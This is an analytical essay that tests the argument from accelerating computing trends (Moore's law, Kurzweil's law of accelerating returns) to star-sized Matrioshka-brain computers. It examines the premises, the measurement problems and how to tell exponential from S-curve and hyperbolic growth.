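# From computing trends to star-sized computers: how to test arguments from accelerating returns

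## The argument from Moore's law to computers built around stars

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components, such as transistors, on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, for decades about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the first version in 1965. The law describes only the number of components, not price-performance (the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys) or how useful a computer is to its owner. A doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32 in a decade, by about a thousand in twenty years and by about a million in forty.

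Some futurists base a much longer argument on this record. Growth of this kind is exponential, which means that the quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time is fixed. They reason that if computing has grown exponentially for decades and technology as a whole behaves like computing, improvement will continue until it reaches the limits of physics, which are very far away. They expect it to lead eventually to computers that use the whole output of a star, and to maximal wish fulfilment, a state in which technology can satisfy almost any desire that physics permits. The best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google. His critics include forecasters, economists and philosophers of mind, who do not all object to the same step.

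### From coal to microchips

The idea is older than the computer. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) measured the progress of society by coal output. By his rough figures, the world's coal output, counted as useful power, doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

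Adams then went beyond his data. He applied the ten-year ratio to the intensity of heat for convenience, and guessed at a slower rate for the eighteenth century. He also ran the series forward to the year 2000, and predicted that by then every American would know how to control "unlimited power". He answered doubters by pointing out that two generations, including John Stuart Mill, had expected growth to give way to a stationary period, but coal had kept doubling. Yet he left other endings open, writing that the human mind must reach its limits if it grew like a vegetable.

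A doubling every ten years produces enormous numbers but never an infinite one. Growth can become infinite at a particular date only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) divided history into phases and supposed that each lasted the square root of the number of years in the one before. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the Electric Phase would last about seventeen and a half years and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase ran a hundred years longer, thought would reach its limit in about 2025. Adams also gave successive phases the values 6, 36 and 1,296, each the square of the last, which made the twentieth century "a straight line to infinity".

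*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of such predictions, presents the coal and the year 2025 as one story, but the coal figures play no part in the date. The date comes from taking square roots of years, and the result depends on the unit of time. If the 300 years are counted as 3,600 months, the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years, and thought reaches its limit in about 1906, some three years before Adams finished the essay. It is uncertain how seriously he meant any of this. Burich (1987) stresses Adams's love of paradox and holds that historians have misread his mixing of science and history.

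The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls this a forecast by von Neumann, but it is Ulam's summary of a talk between friends and contains no date or curve. The word has since taken on two meanings. A mathematical singularity is the finite date at which a growth formula goes to infinity. A technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by very rapid technological progress, usually through AI, and someone can believe in it without believing in the formula.

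*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) supplied a mechanism based on feedback. I. J. Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in a paragraph that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used as the starting point for his own study of the question. The argument doesn't rely on a trend line, so whether it is sound doesn't depend on how quickly chips have improved.

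The computer scientist and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge combined the trend and the feedback. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) observed that progress in computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve". Largely on that basis, he expected people to create greater than human intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Fisher and Severini also point to the role of competition in the paper. Vinge thought people would stop at nothing to get there first because they had so much to gain.

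Kurzweil also starts from Moore's law, but he answers the objection that every technology eventually reaches a limit. He agrees that a single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth is almost exponential at first, slows as it nears a ceiling and then levels off. But he argues that before it levels off, another technology takes over, as the transistor took over from the vacuum tube, and improves along a steeper curve, so overall growth stays exponential. His law of accelerating returns is the claim that technology as a whole improves exponentially or faster because each advance helps to produce the next.

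Fisher and Severini report that he traces the law from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life, brains and tools, to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. After that, he expects intelligence to spread from Earth and "saturate" the universe, reorganising matter and energy to compute as well as possible.

### Dyson's shell and Bradbury's nested computers

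One rough design for matter reorganised in this way starts with capturing a star's light. Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, and Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) recounts how the physicist Freeman Dyson, wondering how to use all of it, thought of enclosing a star in technology. The collectors would have to give off as heat the energy they absorbed as light, so from a distance the star would dim while the structure glowed in the infrared. Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 as a way to search for alien life, since astronomers could look for that glow. He thought of the structure as a place to live. It doesn't have to be a rigid shell, and the usual term now is a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light.

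In 1997 the futurist Robert Bradbury proposed using the structure as a computer instead of a place to live. In a mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) named it the Matrioshka brain after the Russian nesting dolls, remarking that an idea needs a cool name to become popular. He was arguing against the Jupiter brain, an earlier idea for a planet-sized computer. He objected that such a computer could not use all of a star's power without melting and, if solid, would waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

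A Matrioshka brain avoids both problems by spreading the computer over many shells. The innermost shell absorbs starlight and computes at a high temperature. Computing turns concentrated energy into heat without reducing the total, so the shell has to radiate that heat outward or keep getting hotter. The next shell absorbs the heat, uses part of it to compute as it flows towards the shell's colder outer side, and radiates the whole amount outward at a lower temperature. Each further shell does the same. According to *Reversible computing & MBrains* (Bradbury, 1999), the last shell would radiate at or slightly above the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space.

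Cooler shells must be much larger. An ideal radiator at half the temperature gives off one sixteenth as much heat per square metre, so a shell at half the temperature needs sixteen times the area, and four times the radius, to pass on the same power. Each shell would also need a different computing material to suit its temperature. Bradbury's candidates range from titanium carbide through diamond and silicon to organic compounds.

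Bradbury estimated that a single shell might use about 30 per cent of a star's power and a full set of shells 80 to 90 per cent. He put the capacity of the whole structure at between 1,000 and 10,000 trillion times that of the entire human population. He intended it for thinking on the largest possible scale; Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* quotes his phrase "highest capacity thought machine". Charles Stross gives it another use in his novel *Accelerando* (2005), where it runs uploaded human minds in virtual worlds.

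Anyone who meets the design as the end point of a trend needs to know how fully it has been worked out. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) begins its background with a section on computer trends and later devotes a chapter to limits of power, size, material, longevity and thought. The paper is only an outline, and in a reply to a reader that December, Bradbury described it as closer to a collection of notes than to a formal presentation. He also conceded that size has diminishing returns, because signals cannot travel faster than light and so a larger brain thinks more slowly. The energy and material needs are vast. Scientists have not dropped the general idea, though. Centauri Dreams describes a later proposal, by the astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues, for computers made from the carbon-rich material that condenses in the winds of ageing stars.

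People who predict such futures usually promise great benefits from them. Adams wrote of Americans with unlimited power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and of a future he called "unimaginably great", as quoted by Fisher and Severini. Eden describes a version of the singularity in which people merge with their technology and overcome disease, ageing, hunger and most present sources of misery. The most extreme version of the promise is maximal wish fulfilment, in which there is enough computing to design any medicine or machine and to simulate any experience, and the only unmet desires are those that physics rules out. Even if Bradbury's shells worked exactly as he drew them, they would show only that a great deal of computing was available, not that it would bring any of these benefits.

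### The inference, step by step

Written out in full, the route from chips to stars and on to wish fulfilment has five premises.

1. The data show acceleration: computing, and technology more widely, has improved by larger and larger amounts over a long period.
2. The curve is exponential or faster, and is not the early part of an S-curve.
3. The causes of the trend will persist, or new causes will replace them, for as long as the outcome requires.
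4. Physics and industry leave room for growth all the way to the outcome.
5. More computing yields the promised benefits.

From these it follows that computers on the scale of stars will come, and wish fulfilment with them.

Simple arithmetic shows why the inference attracts people. Bradbury's lower figure, a quadrillion times the capacity of all human brains, is about fifty doublings, which would take a century at two years each, counted from the day when the world's computers match humanity. Large errors in the target barely change the date. If the machine needed a thousand times more computing than he supposed, ten more doublings would supply it, adding only twenty years. The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. If each doubling took five years, the century would become 250 years, and if growth stopped, there would be no date to forecast. Any forecast that names a year therefore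 depends almost entirely on the second and third premises, and a chart of past chips is not direct evidence for either.

The main objections to the claim that technology as a whole is accelerating come from economists. Productivity, the output an economy gets from a given input, is perhaps the closest measure of general progress. Fisher and Severini cite research on the slowdown in its growth in most industrialised countries over several decades. Chips could have improved rapidly while the rest of technology did not. Other economists expect AI to reverse the slowdown, especially if it becomes able to do most kinds of work as well as people.

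Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose early data Kurzweil used, disputes the shape of the curve. He holds that anything subject to competition has a natural limit and so follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one for an exponential. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. This concedes that growth will level off. If the only dispute is about when, the past curve alone cannot settle it, and someone has to say where the limit is and why.

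In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so steady progress requires more and more effort. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson add that slow innovation in one sector can hold back every sector that depends on it. The systems theorist Graeme Snooks objects to the method. He argues that the models Kurzweil and others fit to history do not support their conclusions, and that explaining the pattern requires a more dynamic model.

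The premise that there is room for growth gets less attention in this literature than the other premises, although Bradbury challenged his own argument on this point in his chapter on limits.

The last premise has faced criticism the longest. John Searle and Colin McGinn argued in the 1980s that nobody understood intelligence or consciousness well enough to build them, and Fisher and Severini read them as holding that intelligence may belong to biology alone. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, wrote in 2018 that many obstacles stood between existing AI and anything like general human intelligence. These objections bear only partly on the premise, because a machine that finds a cure has delivered the benefit whether or not a philosopher would call it intelligent. The harder question for the enthusiast is whether computing can supply what people want.

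Some well-known criticisms don't address any of the five premises. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but sees no reason to rank that step above earlier leaps in complexity. His objection is about how much the outcome would matter. Several writers accuse Kurzweil of presenting religion as science. His talk of the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change invites the charge, but a prediction can sound religious and still be right, so the premises still need checking. Fisher and Severini doubt that the deepest questions in the debate have scientific answers. This seems too pessimistic for several of the premises. Ordinary evidence can settle whether someone has measured a quantity properly, or how much energy a shell of collectors needs.

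### Inevitable, or merely possible

Fisher and Severini distinguish two levels of confidence in the claim that AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks will transform society. The distinction applies just as well to claims about stellar computers. Strong transformationalists, as they call them, hold that the transformation is inevitable. Vinge wrote in this spirit in 1983, when he was surer of the Singularity than of the process that would lead to it, and Kurzweil calls it our "destiny". Weak transformationalists treat it as a matter of probability. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the arrival of "posthumanity" depend on two conditions he thought likely but not certain, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible.

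In the argument from Moore's law, the strong claim is that the outcome is inevitable and that people can already date it. The weak claim is that the outcome is possible and deserves some probability. Suppose a reader gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. That is too low to support the strong claim but more than enough to support the weak one, since one in three is a very high probability for a change of this size.

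The weak claim doesn't need every premise either. A civilisation whose growth became very slow could still build a Dyson swarm if it lasted long enough. Modis could be right about all his S-curves, and Bloom and colleagues could be right that ideas are getting harder to find, and a computer around a star would still be possible. Their evidence can undermine the predicted date, and with it the claim that the computer is inevitable. To rule out the computer altogether, a critic would have to show that physics forbids it or that no civilisation could ever build the industry it requires. To rule out the wish fulfilment, a critic would only have to show that the computer could exist without the benefits.

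The sceptics divide along the same line. Weak sceptics such as Modis accept fitting curves to long stretches of history but object to the particular curve. Strong sceptics such as Boden doubt that anyone can make meaningful predictions about technology over such spans, or think the attempt a poor use of effort. If she is right, Kurzweil's mid-2040s date has no basis, and neither does a confident claim that the event will never happen, because that is also a prediction over the same span.

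The weak claim is too vague to guide a decision, because "some probability" could mean one chance in two or one in a billion. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that machines would probably reach human-level intelligence by mid-century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts' answers reflected the same arguments. Singularity thinking was common in the field, about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and fewer than a third of the people approached for the more recent survey replied.

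## Checking the measurements behind an accelerating curve

The premise that the data show acceleration needs checking, even though it looks like the safest of the five. Nobody doubts that computers have improved enormously, but the argument depends on a particular rate of improvement in a particular quantity. Before judging a curve's shape, a reader needs to know what its author measured and how the author picked the points.

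### What Moore's law counts

Moore's 1965 article was about cost. A chip with too few components wastes its packaging, and a chip with too many is too often faulty, so at any time a certain number of components per chip makes each component cheapest. Moore saw that this number was doubling every year. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* keeps the qualification about cost, describing a doubling in the components that could be "economically packed" on a chip. By 1975 Moore was instead counting the components on the most complex chips anyone made, and had revised the doubling time to two years.

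In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi traces how other people changed Moore's claim about the number of components on a chip. Through the 1980s and 1990s, they restated it as a doubling of a chip's processing power, then of computing power in general, then of the computing power that a fixed sum buys. They usually gave the doubling time as 18 months. Moore never used that figure for components, and he complained that his name had become attached to "everything that changes exponentially".

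Transistor counts, computer speed, price-performance and total computing are different series, and evidence for one isn't evidence for another. Twice as many transistors won't make a computer twice as fast if it spends most of its time waiting for data. A faster chip doesn't mean cheaper computing if its price has risen as well. Total installed computing also depends on how many machines people buy, so it can grow while price-performance stands still. This matters for the stellar computer because Bradbury's fifty doublings are of total computing, while Kurzweil usually cites price-performance. The economist Arnold Kling notes that most writers treat Moore's law and falling computing costs as the same thing. Kurzweil's forecast depends on costs falling at the same rate long after chips have stopped shrinking.

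Tuomi compared each version of the law with the record up to about 2000. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and its Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million. If the number had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more than it did. Tuomi also found that growth was uneven, with a doubling time of roughly 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Transistor counts then rose sharply, largely because Intel began putting memory, which packs more densely, on the same piece of silicon. A Celeron processor of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and the next version, a couple of months later, had 19 million because of the added memory.

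A chart-maker has just as much freedom in choosing dates. The 16-kilobit memory chip was on sale in 1976, but Tuomi would date it to 1983, based on the number shipped. At one doubling every two years, a shift of seven years changes the expected component count by a factor of eleven. Most charts of Moore's law don't include an explanation of how the chips were dated. Moore was also loose in checking his own prediction. He had predicted 65,000 components by 1975, and that year he confirmed the trend with a memory device that held 16,384 bits. According to Tuomi, Moore plotted the device at about 32,000 components and then did his calculations as if it had 64,000.

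Prices come closest to what Kurzweil needs, but they are the hardest to measure. The median price of a desktop computer roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990, yet nobody thinks computing became more expensive, so economists adjust for quality, for example by estimating what buyers pay for extra speed or memory. The studies available by the early 1990s found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 20 to 30 per cent a year. Tuomi mistakenly converts this into a halving every 45 or 32 months. A price that falls by 20 per cent a year halves in about 37 months, and one that falls by 30 per cent halves in about 23. Both are still slower than halving every 18 months, which would require a fall of 37 per cent a year.

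Estimates of how fast computer prices fell in the late 1990s depend on whose adjustment one accepts. Tuomi cites an estimate by Ernst Berndt and colleagues that desktop prices fell by 41 per cent a year from 1994 to 1999, which halves them every 16 months. He also cites Ariel Pakes, who estimated that PC prices fell by about 17 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, which halves them every 45 months. If people spent the same amount on computing every year, fifty doublings would take about 66 years at the first rate and 186 years at the second.

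Kurzweil replies that the overall exponential holds despite these problems. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he calls Moore's law just one method of bringing exponential growth to computers, so irregularities in one company's processors matter little to him. He is right on this point, and Tuomi's own figures support him. An increase from 2,250 transistors to 42 million in 29 years is a doubling every 24 and a half months, almost exactly the rate Moore gave in 1975. Tuomi also cites Robert Gordon's finding that quality-adjusted mainframe prices fell by 22 per cent a year from 1951 to 1984. At that rate, a fixed sum bought about 3,600 times as much computing at the end of the period as at the start. The period also begins eight years before the first chip. Tuomi's claim that Moore's law "never was valid" holds only for strict versions of the law.

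Tuomi has the stronger argument about precision. There was little evidence for the 18-month doubling time, and the rate changes with the data series, the dates and the method of adjustment. This is a serious problem for forecasts of a specific year, which depend on the doubling time, but it doesn't undermine the claim that computing has improved by a huge factor over many decades.

### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

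Data on chips and prices can show only that computing has improved. Kurzweil uses history to support the larger claim that technology as a whole accelerates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer, with the time since each milestone on the horizontal axis and the wait until the next one on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The points lie close to a straight line, running from waits of a billion years or more down to waits of a few decades.

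Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explains how he compiled some of the data behind Kurzweil's milestone charts. He collected fifteen timelines of turning points, with 302 events, and merged events with similar dates into 28 milestones. He acknowledges that only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One of the weaker sources was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar covered the whole span and came with dates.

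The main problem is that people remember recent events in more detail than old ones, and better sources would not remove it. Most readers could name several inventions from the past forty years, but hardly anyone could name two from the forty years around 3000 BC. Records are lost, and historians group the remaining events together. Modis's list combines the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method into a single milestone, although they span well over a century. It counts the transistor and the Internet as separate milestones, although he dates them 45 years apart.

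A list that thins out in this way tends to give a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Suppose each event on the list is *k* times as old as the next. An event that happened *a* years ago is followed by one that happened *a/k* years ago, so the wait between them is *a*(1 − 1/*k*). Taking logarithms gives

log(wait) = log(*a*) + log(1 − 1/*k*),

which is a straight line with a slope of one, whatever the value of *k*. The spacing doesn't have to be regular, either. If *k* wanders between 1.5 and 4, the wait varies between a third and three quarters of the event's age, and on a chart that covers nine or ten powers of ten such a difference hardly shows. Modis's milestones have this spacing. Each is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next, except for the last pair, which he dates to 50 and 5 years before 2000.

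The line slopes because old events on the list are sparse, not just because of the axes. If important events had come at a steady pace and someone had listed them all, the waits between them would be similar and the line would be flat. Old events may be sparse because less happened, or because people have forgotten or merged most of what did. The chart looks the same in both cases, so a reader can't use it to determine which is true.

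In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber lists the main chapters of human history, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer, and finds that they fall at intervals that keep halving and converge in about 2040. He then warns readers not to trust this pattern. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the convergence, so he had a motive to notice patterns that put it within his lifetime. He adds that the historians whose lists Kurzweil uses are all contemporary and presumably share a similar bias.

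Schmidhuber then imagined a historian in 1525. Western printing had arrived around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 96 years, and history would converge in 1540. He suggested that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past, so that the period between two and four lifetimes ago gets as much memory as the period between four and eight. If so, events will seem to speed up towards whatever date someone looks back from.

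In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) cites Schmidhuber in warning readers about possible data selection in Kurzweil's plots. Hutter takes a technological singularity seriously and thinks a lack of desire for one is the most likely thing to prevent it, so his warning doesn't come from dislike of Kurzweil's conclusion.

Modis has argued both sides. In 2012 he wrote that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern in his milestones. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) replies that the most important events probably survive in memory. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance on, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten a major one. This is a fair answer about forgetting, but it doesn't deal with merging. It also means that a curve said to cover 700,000 years depends mostly on about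 six points.

None of this shows that acceleration isn't real. Coal output and transistor counts don't depend on anyone's memory, and both grew exponentially for long periods. But the milestone chart is Kurzweil's evidence that the same pattern holds for technology as a whole, and it can't support that claim.

### Modis on good fits and missing milestones

Enthusiasts often defend a curve by citing its R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. Modis objects that a high value doesn't show which curve is right. Two straight lines correlate perfectly even if one is nearly vertical and the other nearly horizontal, yet nobody would use one to represent the other. Almost any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate well.

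His example is the output of the American economy, which Kurzweil presented as exponential with a correlation close to 1. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the data and compared them by chi-square, a measure of the total mismatch between curve and data. The S-curve fit better, scoring 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential. The comparison shows that the high correlation did not establish that the growth was exponential. But it slightly favors the S-curve, which has an extra adjustable number and can imitate an exponential as closely as one likes, so an unconstrained fit should never do worse. In 2025 Modis reported an R-squared of 0.985 for his own curve of history. He also checked that the fit had no overall bias, which addresses the problem in his example of the two lines, but a rival curve might pass the same tests.

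Modis has tried to test the accelerating trend by counting new milestones. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the wait until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to that wait, and a curve fitted to past changes gives dates for future milestones. An exponential fit put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. An S-curve, which Modis believes all natural growth follows, put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2022) reports that he counted no new milestones, although the exponential fit implied five by then.

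The count is less fair than it looks because Modis decides what qualifies. He pooled other people's lists to get the original 28, but used his own judgement to arrive at zero. When an acquaintance told him that Facebook mattered as much as the Internet, he doubted that anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. He may well be right, but he doesn't hold the Internet to the same test, even though he also asks whether people will remember it. Someone who counted the smartphone and CRISPR gene editing would get a different total.

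Modis's 2022 paper grew out of a talk he gave in September 2021. In 2025 he added AI to the total as a milestone comparable to the Internet, dated 2023. One milestone is still far short of five, so the exponential he fitted has failed on any reasonable count. That doesn't mean Kurzweil's forecast has failed, because the fit reached infinity more than twenty years before Kurzweil's date, and Modis had conceded in 2012 that the method could easily be wrong by more than twenty years.

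The S-curve's prediction was also wrong, since AI arrived ten years earlier than it predicted. With AI on the list, the last three gaps between milestones are 50, 45 and 28 years, so by Modis's own measure change was still speeding up in 2023. The slowdown he expects lies entirely in the part of the curve that has no data. After revising his data and refitting the curve, he now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, instead of the 2078 given by the older fit. For this version he also used a new timeline of 25 events that ChatGPT supplied and he checked and edited.

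In a fairer test, people who don't know either forecast would choose the milestones, using rules both sides had agreed on beforehand. Until someone runs that test, the count is decent evidence against one steep curve but very weak evidence for Modis's alternative.

### Signs of a badly chosen series

The worst sign is a quantity that nobody could measure independently. In the Edge piece, Kurzweil says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress. The arithmetic is correct: if the first decade runs at twice today's rate and each later decade at twice the rate of the one before, the ten decades add up to about 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. But no instrument or agreed procedure can measure a year of progress, so the figure only restates the doubling that Kurzweil assumed.

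Other signs take a few minutes to look for:

- The quantity changes partway through. Henry Adams measured coal and then applied its doubling time to heat.
- The events get denser towards the author's own lifetime, and would have done so for an author in any other century.
- The margin of error grows with age. Schmidhuber allows each of his dates an error of about 10 per cent, which for the invention of agriculture is a thousand years either way.
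- The chart shows selected products with no rule for selecting or dating them. Tuomi's trends looked ragged partly because he plotted nearly every processor Intel had listed.
- One added or reclassified point moves the forecast by decades.

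## Telling an exponential from an S-curve or a hyperbola

The argument's second premise is that growth is exponential or faster, rather than the early part of an S-curve. Even careful measurements of the past don't settle this, because the curves look almost alike for most of their length. A few simple equations show how closely they match and when they diverge.

### Growth that depends on its own size

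Most models of growth link the speed at which a quantity rises to the size it has already reached. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the form that economists usually choose:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is the quantity, for example the computing that a fixed sum buys, and d*A*/d*t* is its speed of growth. The constant *k* sets the pace, and the exponent *r* sets the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 0, *A* grows at a constant speed. If *r* is below 0, growth slows as *A* gets larger. Between 0 and 1, growth speeds up but stays slower than any exponential; at one half, for instance, *A* rises with the square of time. At 1, the speed is proportional to *A*, which gives the exponential *A* = *A*₀eᵏᵗ, with a fixed doubling time of about 0.69/*k*. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date.

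The exponent *r* determines how doubling times change, with each doubling taking 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. At *r* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

Much smaller departures from *r* = 1 also make a large difference over many doublings. Suppose the first of the fifty doublings up to Bradbury's Matrioshka brain takes two years. All fifty then take 100 years at *r* = 1, 29 years at 1.1 and 864 years at 0.9. Yet the first five take 10 years at *r* = 1, 8.7 years at 1.1 and 11.5 years at 0.9. Tuomi found doubling times from 22 to 54 months among Intel's processors alone, so a decade of data like his could not separate the three cases. Researchers who try to estimate *r* for AI research face the same difficulty.

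Growth with *r* above 1 has happened. The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (Princeton CITP, 2018) that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that the human population's growth rate had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 per cent, and that almost every measure of human output had also sped up over the long run. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to *r* = 2. The pattern held while the growth rate rose about a thousandfold, and it broke down within a few years of a 1960 forecast that extended it to infinity.

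### Adding a ceiling

To give exponential growth a ceiling *K*, subtract a term that is tiny at first and becomes important later:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

The bracket is the unused share of the ceiling. While *A* is far below *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Absolute growth is fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, and falls toward zero as *A* approaches *K*. The result is the logistic curve, which biologists use for populations such as rabbits in a fenced field, where the grass eventually limits their number.

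Suppose computing doubles every two years and the ceiling is 1,000 times today's level. Then *A*/*K* is 0.001, and growth today is only 0.1 per cent slower than a pure exponential, which lengthens the two-year doubling time by about 18 hours. The inflection point comes in about 20 years. If the ceiling is a million times today's level, the inflection point comes in about 40 years, and today's slowdown is a thousand times smaller.

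The same data are just as compatible with growth that runs away. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that people add to technical knowledge at a steady pace, that computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and that each addition multiplies the speed of computers. His equations then reduce to the logistic equation with a plus sign in place of the minus:

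d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 + *A*/*K*)

Here *K* is the level at which computers contribute as much as people do, rather than a ceiling. If that level is 1,000 times today's, growth is now 0.1 per cent faster than a pure exponential, and it becomes infinite in about 20 years, almost exactly when the S-curve reaches its inflection point.

| Years from now | S-curve (ceiling 1,000) | Exponential | Moravec's feedback |
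|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| 16 | 204 | 256 | 344 |
| 18 | 339 | 512 | 1,047 |
| 20 | 506 | 1,024 | infinite since year 19.9 |

After ten more years of growth, the three curves still differ by only about 3 per cent. Published estimates of how fast computer prices fell in the late 1990s ranged from 17 to 41 per cent a year, so a 3 per cent difference over a decade would be too small to detect. Moravec says one version of his curve "might be mistaken for exponential" early on. He also concedes that his assumption about knowledge is too optimistic, because many discoveries make earlier ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect.

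The S-curve becomes easier to recognise when *A* reaches a tenth of the ceiling, since the growth rate has by then fallen by 10 per cent. In the example, this happens after about 14 years, only six years before the inflection point.

### What "every exponential ends" leaves out

Critics often respond to a rising curve by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. In the example, that is true whether the ceiling is 1,000 or a million, but the two outcomes differ by a factor of a thousand in height and by 20 years in timing. If the ceiling were more than a quadrillion times the starting level, the curve would even pass Bradbury's figure on its way up. The objection works only if the ceiling is low, so the critic has to say where it is.

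Early data are a poor guide to where an S-curve will level off. Modis fitted one to the world's population in the twentieth century, and it levels off below ten billion. He fitted another to the population since the time of Christ, and its ceiling is 1.75 trillion, which the world would reach in about 2700. He gives the uncertainty on the larger figure as up to 75 per cent either way, but even the bottom of that range is more than forty times the other ceiling. He also says the second curve has run 23 per cent of its course. The population in 2000 was six billion, about a third of one per cent of 1.75 trillion, so at least one of his numbers is wrong.

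People who name a date for the bend tend to choose the present. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *all exponentials are eventually s curves* says the natural mistake is to draw the curve with ourselves at the halfway point when we may be at the 1 per cent mark. From the halfway point the quantity can only double, whereas from 1 per cent it can still grow a hundredfold. Another participant replied that people who ignore the ceiling become overconfident too. Modis's 2025 curve of human complexity looks like an example of the first mistake, since its fitted midpoint falls at milestone 13.75 of fourteen, the last of which is AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) likewise puts the inflection point of one measure of AI progress in the recent past.

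Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve) collects earlier cases. For years, energy forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off, but it continued. For a trend whose causes nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the simplest version, a trend that is *t* years old has a chance of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of lasting at least *s* more years, so a seven-year-old trend has a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years.

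Fifty doublings at two years each would take another century. Moore's law is 61 years old, so by Lindy's law it has about a 38 per cent chance of lasting that long. Kurzweil's trend in price-performance, if it began in about 1900, has a 56 per cent chance. The difference comes entirely from the choice of series. The rule is also only for people with no better information, and engineers know a good deal about what limits a chip.

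### How much growth remains at the knee

Modis has tried to estimate how high the ceiling is, starting from what Kurzweil often calls the "knee" of the curve. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil writes that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first but becomes explosive and transformative beyond the knee. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the apparent bend moves whenever someone rescales the vertical axis. He therefore takes the knee to be the time when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious impact on society. He claims that the process can grow only about tenfold from that point before it reaches its ceiling.

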